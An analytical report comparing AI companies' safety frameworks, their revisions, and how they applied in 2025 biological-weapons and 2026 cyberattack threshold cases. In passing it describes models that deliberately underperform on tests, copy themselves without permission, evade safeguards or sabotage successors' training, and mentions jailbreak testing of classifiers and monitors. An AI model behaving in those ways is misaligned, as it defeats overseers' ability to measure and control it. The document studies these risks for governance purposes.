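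Scorecards that cover more than the frameworks can rank companies quite differently. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in this study because it wrote more explicit promises. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do and publish, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Better wording in a framework would therefore be weak evidence that its developer acts more safely, even if everyone agreed on how to score the wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chaired, likewise found little evidence on how effective the frameworks are in practice.

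### Dangers that nobody listed

Even a strict clause has no effect if the company never notices that its model has crossed the threshold. Collman, Rogero and Brewer base their objection on this problem in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 and wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

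One critique of five frameworks compares AI development to walking through a minefield. The companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some work on better detectors, but they make almost no allowance for mines they cannot detect yet. The critique argues that a company should estimate the chances that it has failed to foresee a dangerous ability, that its tests have missed one, and that it cannot build adequate safeguards. It should then add up the remaining risk and stop if that exceeds the expected benefit. None of the five frameworks sets out a process for doing this.

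Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but it also promised to make a compelling case that it had not left out any substantial threat. They argue that a company could leave persuasion out because it had estimated the risk to be small, but not because it didn't understand the risk.

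They also object when a company states its own assessment as a fact. Google DeepMind described measures for models that "pose" severe risks, when it could only mean models it had assessed as posing them. A model may fail a test of an ability it has, because the testers didn't know how to draw it out or because the model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which is newer than the version they reviewed, allows for some of this. In a passage METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

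Researchers at MIRI want companies to publish probabilities of catastrophic failure, as NASA does. Even if these numbers are guesses, they argue, companies can update them as they learn more, and critics can challenge them once they are public. They also suspect that companies avoid publishing them because an honest estimate of the total risk would look unacceptable. That suspicion rests partly on their view that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, a view many AI researchers would dispute.

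The SaferAI scores support the narrower complaint, which doesn't depend on that view. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown kinds of danger, and the other three scored 10% or less. None of the twelve defined the risk it would accept by both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

Anthropic's current policy partly addresses the objection. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, both for each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. But it doesn't have to put a probability on that risk or name a level at which it would stop.

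## What each revision tightened, loosened or removed

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its policy, numbered 1.0 to 3.4. OpenAI published two versions of its Preparedness Framework in that time, and in August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the second. Comparing the versions shows which promises each company retained and which it dropped as its models grew more capable.

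The table draws on OpenAI's announcements and Anthropic's log of its own changes. The last column describes how close the company's models were to the thresholds that each change affected.

| Date | Version | Main changes | Direction | How close models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Promised a pause if safeguards fell behind | First version | Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2 |
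| December 2023 | OpenAI (Beta) | Barred the release of models above medium risk | First version | OpenAI had rated no model high |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Lengthened the interval between tests; widened the escape clause | Mostly loosened | Below ASL-3, whose safeguards Anthropic was building |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the research threshold in two | Clarified, slightly tightened | Close to ASL-3, but the new thresholds lay beyond it |
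| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Replaced the medium-risk limit; dropped persuasion; added a clause on rivals | Mixed | Two months before OpenAI reported that its models were approaching High in biology |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded more insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Loosened | Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped the pause commitment; added Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Loosened on safeguards, tightened on reporting | Anthropic had just called the lower research threshold hard to rule out |
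| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Reworded the research threshold | Clarified | Anthropic's notice doesn't say |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews | Tightened | No threshold affected |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | Anthropic's notice doesn't say |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite announced | To cover safeguards during training as well as release | Unfinished | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra |

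Anthropic's revisions tightened mainly its rules on reporting and oversight, and loosened mainly the requirements for safeguards it did not yet have and its duty to wait until it had them.

### Anthropic's early corrections

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the extra days had let staff get better performance from the models. It therefore extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised sixfold safety margin. The company could not predict abilities that precisely, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

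Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track whether it was following its rules. Both changes weakened the protection against a model crossing a threshold between tests. Still, of all the revisions, this one looks most like a company learning from practice, because the old rules took up staff time rather than reducing sales, and Anthropic's explanation is specific enough to be believable.

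In the same update, Anthropic included a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards and labelled it non-binding. The plan had four layers: checks on who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring by other models, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months later. Staff had a design before any model triggered the requirement, which fits the view that the frameworks work as planning exercises. It is unclear from the plan whether staff would have worked on it as hard without the threat of a pause.

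### How the escape clauses widened

Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it.

Williams and Freund describe how version 2.0 widened this exception. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The exception required neither a malicious rival nor an emergency. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

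Suppose Alder has to hold back Heron for three months, and a competitor is about to launch a similar model with weaker filters. Alder would have to wait under a clause like Anthropic's first one, but could go ahead under the wider second one. Alder would most want to abandon its promise when a competitor was about to overtake it, and the wider clause would often apply then. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, well away from the public commitment that opened the policy.

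OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It is narrower than Anthropic's second version in one respect, because a rival must have released a high-risk system. OpenAI also promised to "rigorously confirm" that the risk had changed before adjusting its requirements. But under both clauses, the company that wants to be released from its promise decides whether the conditions hold.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

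OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. Staff rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and OpenAI could release it only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower. The 2025 version has only the high and critical levels, and it lets OpenAI release a model rated high. OpenAI therefore appears to have raised its release limit by one level.

The real change was smaller, because the two versions rate different things. Suppose staff had rated Heron high in biology under the 2023 rules. They would have added refusals and monitoring, then rated it again. If the new rating had been medium, Heron could have gone on sale. Under the 2025 rules, High describes what Heron can do without safeguards, so the rating doesn't change when staff add them. The Safety Advisory Group instead considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

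Both versions therefore let OpenAI sell a dangerous model with good safeguards. OpenAI dropped the second rating, a single published result that determined whether it could release a model. This made compliance with the rule harder to check, though not necessarily easier to achieve, since OpenAI's own staff had assigned the ratings.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety policies, found the new structure more sensible. The 2023 version had one sentence on misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Stein-Perlman welcomed the new version's attention to misalignment in models that OpenAI uses internally, but thought the proposed safeguards against it were inadequate.

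OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. The 2023 framework would have rated a model critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these conditions.

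In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that society as a whole has to deal with many kinds of AI persuasion, but does not accept that it could cope with a model at the old critical level. He also objects that such a framework is meant to track dangers "long before they become problems". This second objection is about planning, because even if persuasion would never have delayed a product, OpenAI lost a reason to keep measuring it.

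It is unclear whether the old rule on persuasion was about to restrict OpenAI. The company had been rating its leading models medium, which allowed it to sell them but was one level below the rating that would have required it to withhold them.

Requiring a danger to be measurable creates another problem, because a danger can be serious before anyone has a good test for it. OpenAI partly allows for this with a separate list of "research categories", which includes models that copy themselves without permission, deliberately underperform on tests, or get round their safeguards. OpenAI is still working out how these could cause severe harm and how to test for them.

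### Anthropic drops the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, dated February 24, 2026, was the largest rewrite of any framework so far. Anthropic removed the opening commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, along with the promise to pause. It also dropped its unilateral promise to protect its most capable models from theft by state-backed attackers, a standard RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic now recommends that standard for the whole industry and says it will "strive to advance" such recommendations, but it does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

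The earlier policy described safeguards for two levels beyond current models. The new one covers only the next level, because Anthropic considers it "overly rigid" to specify more. Anthropic also replaced its two research thresholds with a single, higher one. If a model had reached the lower of the old thresholds, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was misaligned. Anthropic now recommends a similar document to the industry but does not promise to write one.

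Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which it had previously listed as a danger under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this and guessed that Anthropic thought these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company can keep testing for a danger that its policy doesn't mention, but the removal of cyberattacks looked premature within six months. By August, OpenAI was slowing its research because of cyberattacks, and Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its models breaching real-world systems during tests.

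In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report must cover models that only its staff use if they could pose significant extra risk. An outside party now checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The policy now also covers sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with the training of its successors. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a comparable cost.

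Anthropic also now starts with the ASL-3 protections it already has, and adds stronger ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous, and by the time better studies finished, more powerful models were already available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while rivals continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research.

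Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would betray the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for openly removing a promise instead, because outsiders would have found looser definitions much harder to notice.

The unclear test results are a good reason to rewrite thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause. Anthropic could have kept treating unclear results as positive, as it had with biology. The uncertainty became a problem only because the next safeguards might be unaffordable or unattainable, in which case a cautious reading of the tests would have required a pause.

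The argument about rivals therefore matters most, but the escape clause had already covered careless rivals, so version 3.0 changed less in legal terms than the headlines suggested. In practice, it changed who has to justify what. Previously, Anthropic would have had to establish that a rival's safeguards fell short before relaxing its own. Now it can continue without its own unless the conditions for a delay are met, though it must explain the remaining risk in its reports.

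### A broken promise?

Some critics accused Anthropic of making its commitment sound firmer than it was. Williams and Freund largely agree, writing that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. They note that others think the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest.

The two GovAI researchers began with a "rather negative" view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They agree that a company acting alone faces a real problem, and they value the new reports, particularly on models in internal use. But they worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments and not the reporting. They also think that if only common rules can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company is obliged to push harder for regulation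 and not just observe that such rules look unlikely.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap goals. Such a promise would remain reasonable whatever rivals did, and outsiders could check it if Anthropic published the figures. The lack of such a promise is a better reason to criticise version 3.0 than the removal of the pause commitment, which an escape clause had already weakened.

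The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is strongest for people who acted on the impression it gave, such as employees who joined because of it. The text supports the charge less, since it had always allowed for amendments and had contained an escape clause from the beginning. But Anthropic put the commitment in the opening sentence and the escape clause in a footnote, which few people read as carefully.

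### The revisions that followed

Anthropic released version 3.1 in April 2026, after readers had found some of the wording unclear. The new research threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of individual researchers. It also said that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, whereas in 2023 it had promised to pause.

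Version 3.2 partly addressed another criticism. Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because its policy required an outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request such a review and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief the Trust regularly. Under version 3.4, of July 2026, any duty to delay still depends on what competitors are doing.

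OpenAI's rewrite has taken longer. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to meet its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it had announced stricter security and monitoring during training, which it had already begun to apply, and promised to add these measures to the framework later. Comparing only the published versions would not show this change, because OpenAI tightened its practice before its text.

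In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* indicated what the new version might contain. OpenAI wanted to require structured safety documents before it continued any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies write to justify a risk. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still developing a framework for it.

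The new version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety* page does not list it among the posts from October 7 to November 9. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that OpenAI's system card of November 17 still used the High and Critical levels. The card rated both models Critical for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released them while the rewrite was unfinished.

Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025. In February it recommended a security level for each threshold and set out a more consistent procedure for approving releases. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the research alone can't explain OpenAI's decision.

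### What timing can prove about motive

Three of the revisions loosened a rule when a threshold was near. OpenAI replaced its medium-risk limit two months before it reported that its models were approaching High in biology. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement in the same month the requirement took effect. Anthropic's version 3.0 came two weeks after the company wrote, on February 10, 2026, that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the lower research threshold.

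A revision made close to a threshold is only weak evidence that a company is dodging its rules, because a company that was honestly learning would also revise them around then. Staff discover the faults in a requirement when they try to carry it out, and they have little reason to try years in advance. Suppose a company learning from experience would make 60% of its revisions close to a threshold, and a company dodging its rules would make 80% there. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of dodging only from 50% to 57% after seeing one such revision. Models also improve so quickly that almost any date is close to some threshold.

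An early revision doesn't show that a company acted in good faith either. Karnofsky had been pushing for Anthropic's new version for a year, so the results of February 2026 can't have prompted it. But Alder also had a reason to rewrite its rule before anyone could connect the change with a product. Anthropic wrote openly that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

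What a company does about a danger after dropping a rule is more informative than the removal itself. Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case for models at the old research threshold. But it had already committed, at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same February notice. This earlier commitment makes it unlikely that Anthropic dropped the rule to avoid the work.

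On security, by contrast, Anthropic did relax a rule that would otherwise have stopped it, and it said so. The company did not have protection against state-backed thieves, did not expect to get it soon, and stopped promising it. The Roadmap contains goals for better security, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model if it misses them.

Anthropic's motives matter much less for deciding whether its old promise was binding than for deciding how far to trust its next one. A company that withdraws a pause commitment because it expects to have to pause has not been bound by it, even if withdrawing it was wise. The commitment may still have sped up the work on ASL-3 while it lasted. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic lists several successes but mentions no pauses.

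## The biological-weapons thresholds of 2025

Between May 22 and August 1, 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that might have been able to help a novice make a biological weapon. None of the companies had proof that its model could do this, but their tests could no longer rule it out. All three added stronger safeguards, and none of them reported delaying a release to do so.

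### What the frameworks required

The three companies were concerned about similar people but measured the help a model might give them against different baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The baseline was what the same person could do in a year with funding and the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold used the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that substantially increases the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties, compared with using no generative AI at all.

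The companies also had different rules for unclear results. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Google DeepMind set a separate alert level below each threshold so that it would study a model more closely before the model became dangerous. OpenAI left unclear cases to the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group.

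If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a subject or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those failed, the company had to withdraw the model from sale or, for a security failure, delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

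### What the tests showed

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. It judged the model well below the threshold, although the model had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. It then decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most capable model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards working before it needed them and expected to have to refine them in use.

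The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tasks. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it described its use of ASL-3 as precautionary. That word makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was, because Anthropic's policy required the upgrade once the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

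OpenAI had more mixed results for ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out long tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent beat earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory procedures but scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On a set of virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, all of which had passed the human average. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

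Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience. Novices would still lack practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could delay even a partly trained person by months.

OpenAI treated the product as High for biological risk, though it conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product had reached that level. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been on the cusp and that each new one added a little more ability. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could pass a threshold without seeing a large jump. OpenAI soon treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High too.

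Google DeepMind asked eight of its experts and seven outsiders to test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on scenarios involving an attacker with few resources. They estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages of an attack, but it did not reliably get a user through all the hardest steps. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert level, and that more study was needed to decide whether it had reached the threshold.

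| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and release date | Claude Opus 4, May 22 | ChatGPT Agent, July 17 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 1 |
| Finding | Could not rule out the threshold | No definitive evidence of reaching High | Alert level reached, threshold undecided |
| Decision | Applied ASL-3 | Treated it as High | Added safeguards and reviewed a safety case |
| Main safeguards against misuse | Classifiers on requests and answers, later review of traffic, rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Refusal training, a two-stage monitor on all traffic, account bans | Blocks on dangerous answers, monitoring with human review, account bans |
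| Protection of the weights | More than 100 new controls, after a narrowing of the standard | Extra controls, with little public detail | Already at the level its framework recommends |
| Reported delay | None | None | None |

### How ready the safeguards were

Anthropic had published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, and the system it launched in May followed that plan closely. Before the release, it paid outside researchers to attack the new classifiers in tests on Sonnet 3.7. They and other testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic developed fixes. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

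Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models. Model weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would make them hard to steal unnoticed. The company called this control preliminary. It had expected ASL-3 security to take 5 to 10% of its staff, and when it activated the standard, 5.2% worked in security or related jobs.

OpenAI published more figures on how well its safeguards worked. A fast classifier passed biology-related conversations to a slower model, which checked whether an answer was dangerous. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related material in tests, and the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven attacks that worked across many requests on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation,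 found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that OpenAI's reliance on monitoring could become a single point of failure, but judged the product more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

Google DeepMind gave no such figures and described its safeguards in general terms. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case before the launch. Outsiders could therefore see that the company had followed its procedure, but they had little basis for judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

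### The change to ASL-3 security

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It changed which employees ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. The new one excluded every insider whom a state had recruited or coerced, and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

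Suppose an engineer at Alder can request two hours on the servers that run Heron. Under a rule like Anthropic's old one, Alder would have to be highly protected against that engineer copying the weights, unless the engineer was a skilled agent of a foreign state. Under the new rule, Alder would not have to meet that standard for the engineer, but it would still have to guard against basic insiders, meaning employees who don't have such access and can't request it.

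Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal a model therefore made little difference. For the threshold on automated research, which also required ASL-3 security, Anthropic argued that the main danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which did not depend on theft.

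Critics thought the change might be large, because Anthropic had not published how many employees could request access. They pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that was weak against insiders might also be weak against outsiders. They also rejected the argument about research, because a model able to do a junior researcher's job could help a careless rival that stole it, and ASL-3 security had to suffice until models reached the next, much higher threshold.

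Anthropic had a partial answer to the concern about stolen accounts. It still had to stop organised criminals, and its new controls required a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, which makes a single hijacked account less useful. Its reasoning about the biological threshold is also fairly convincing, because a novice is much more likely to try a jailbreak than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. The critics have a stronger case on research, where the people most interested in a stolen model would have money and expertise.

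The timing raised a more serious suspicion, that Anthropic had already been breaking its old standard. Its policy required ASL-3 security once the company could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If that happened before May 14 and Anthropic's security met only the new standard, it may have been in breach. The critics acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up or a late audit that found a gap. Anthropic explained why it considered the change safe but not why it made the change that week, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

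Anthropic could have made the same argument about insiders a year earlier, when nobody would have connected it with a product. In October 2024 it listed a structured insider-threat programme among its planned ASL-3 controls, and on the day it activated ASL-3 it was still promising better protection against sophisticated insiders. This suggests that the company valued the protection but had not yet brought it up to the standard it wanted.

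In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) found another promise that Anthropic had dropped before the release. In its 2023 policy, the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were missing.

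Anthropic had dropped that promise because, it said, dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. It recorded the decision in its changelog for March 2025, so the removal was public, though few people would have noticed it. Lovely acknowledged that Anthropic seemed to be keeping most of its commitments, but considered the change to insider security the more significant retreat.

### Why better evidence did not settle the question

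Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic still placed biology in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was either low or high.

The ambiguity comes partly from the quick tests. Google DeepMind says its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need, but that would not be enough on its own. A model that fails such a test is probably safe, but one that passes might still be unable to help a novice through months of laboratory work, where experiments fail for reasons that nobody wrote down. The tests therefore became much less informative once models passed them.

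An uplift trial measures the danger more directly. Researchers give one group of novices an AI model and another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare their results. OpenAI ran a small version for ChatGPT Agent, using timed written quizzes and people with technical backgrounds outside biology. Average scores on one quiz were 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it, while those on the other were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

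OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, and the results suggest there wasn't one. But with 33 to 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI also seems to have left the product's safeguards on, since it reports the study among its tests of those safeguards. If so, the result is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them. And a written quiz can't show whether a person could carry out the work.

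The long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was more realistic, but its results were also ambiguous. This was partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished, and poor performance by the tested model would not establish that the newer ones were safe.

Trials of this kind also need many participants. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and Heron's help would double this to 10%. By a standard calculation, Alder would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 40 in each group, it would expect two successes against four, a gap that could easily arise by chance. A small trial could therefore miss a doubling of the number of people who can make a weapon, even though such an increase would matter a great deal.

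Anthropic added safeguards despite this uncertainty. It had also planned to show its evidence to governments and rival companies once a model crossed a threshold, and to urge them to act. But it found that it could not make a strong case to them with results it could not confidently interpret itself.

### What the frameworks added

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but put only Opus 4 under ASL-3. It left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because that model had improved less on the biological tests. The same classifiers were available for both models, but Anthropic required them only for Opus 4. The framework therefore seems to have determined which model got the safeguards, even if Anthropic would have built them anyway. Some critics doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold, so the framework may also have left that model without safeguards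 it needed.

OpenAI's figures allow a similar comparison. Its smaller model o4-mini, which it did not treat as High in biology, gave safe answers to 78% of the hardest prompts written by specialist testers, while ChatGPT Agent gave safe answers to 88%. On a sample of risky requests resembling real traffic, o4-mini scored 90.5% and ChatGPT Agent scored 96.9%. These scores reflect the models' training alone, before any monitor intervened. OpenAI had other reasons to improve that training in the months between the two releases, so the gains can't all be attributed to the framework.

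The comparison with other companies is rougher. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI was offering o3 and Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some critics thought both models were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed Anthropic's threshold but had much weaker safeguards. All three companies had frameworks, so having one was not enough to produce the same precautions at the same time. Anthropic may have acted first because its rule required it to prove a model safe rather than wait for proof of danger.

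xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a lighter set of safeguards: training the model to refuse, a fixed instruction reminding it of the safety policy, and filters on users' requests. xAI also had a framework by then, but its main biological test was how often a model answered restricted questions, not whether the model could help a novice. It could meet that standard without building a system like Anthropic's.

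Anthropic credits its policy with having encouraged other companies to build biological classifiers. The order of events fits this claim, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their decisions within eleven weeks of Anthropic's. But all three companies may have been responding to the same evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted SecureBio, and Google DeepMind used one of its tests, so specialists could have alarmed all three at about the same time even without a framework.

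### How the two accounts fare

The companies' preparation is the strongest evidence that the frameworks work as planning exercises. Anthropic designed its safeguards seven months before it used them, and OpenAI expanded its work with biosecurity experts because it expected to reach its High capability threshold. But a binding commitment would produce the same pattern if it forced the companies to have safeguards ready before launching their next models. The safeguards were ready, or at least ready enough to satisfy the companies, so the on-time releases aren't evidence that the frameworks weren't binding.

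The companies' candour also fits the planning account. All three disclosed an uncomfortable finding before they had proof, but each did so only when it had safeguards to release with the model. Like Alder with its safeguards ready, they had little reason to insist that their models fell short of the threshold. OpenAI admitted that earlier models were on the cusp, and it is unclear whether it would have classed one of them as High if the safeguards had existed then.

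Anthropic's change to insider security is the part of this case that least supports the view that safety frameworks are binding. The company relaxed a requirement just before it took effect, and no outsider could check whether meeting the old standard would have delayed Opus 4. If it would have, Anthropic rewrote the part of its promise that it had not prepared for while keeping the rest.

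## The cyberattack threshold in 2026

In the biological cases of 2025, each company already had safeguards to release with its model when it disclosed the danger. OpenAI's Astra is a better test of whether a framework binds, because OpenAI was still working on the safeguards when it said that Astra might have crossed a threshold.

The threshold was Critical for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical, and it had released its first model rated High for cyberattacks only in February 2026.

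### Four weeks from warning to release

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules but continued other work on the model. It also began monitoring all of Astra's actions as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyberattack concerns.

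On August 18, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many research jobs involving Astra also remained paused because staff had to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The large run restarted on August 28, but OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

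OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding on September 1. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's experts had set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. It took 29 hours to first succeed against a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

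The results from Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of the 226 problems in Irregular's hardest style, which involve real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven problems in the top category. OpenAI could have cited these results if it had wanted to rate Astra High.

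By September 1, however, OpenAI had little to gain from a lower rating, since it considered its safeguards sufficient and released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The August 7 announcement is better evidence of candour, because OpenAI made it within a day of reaching its conclusion, when the safeguards were unfinished and the admission was likely to cause delays.

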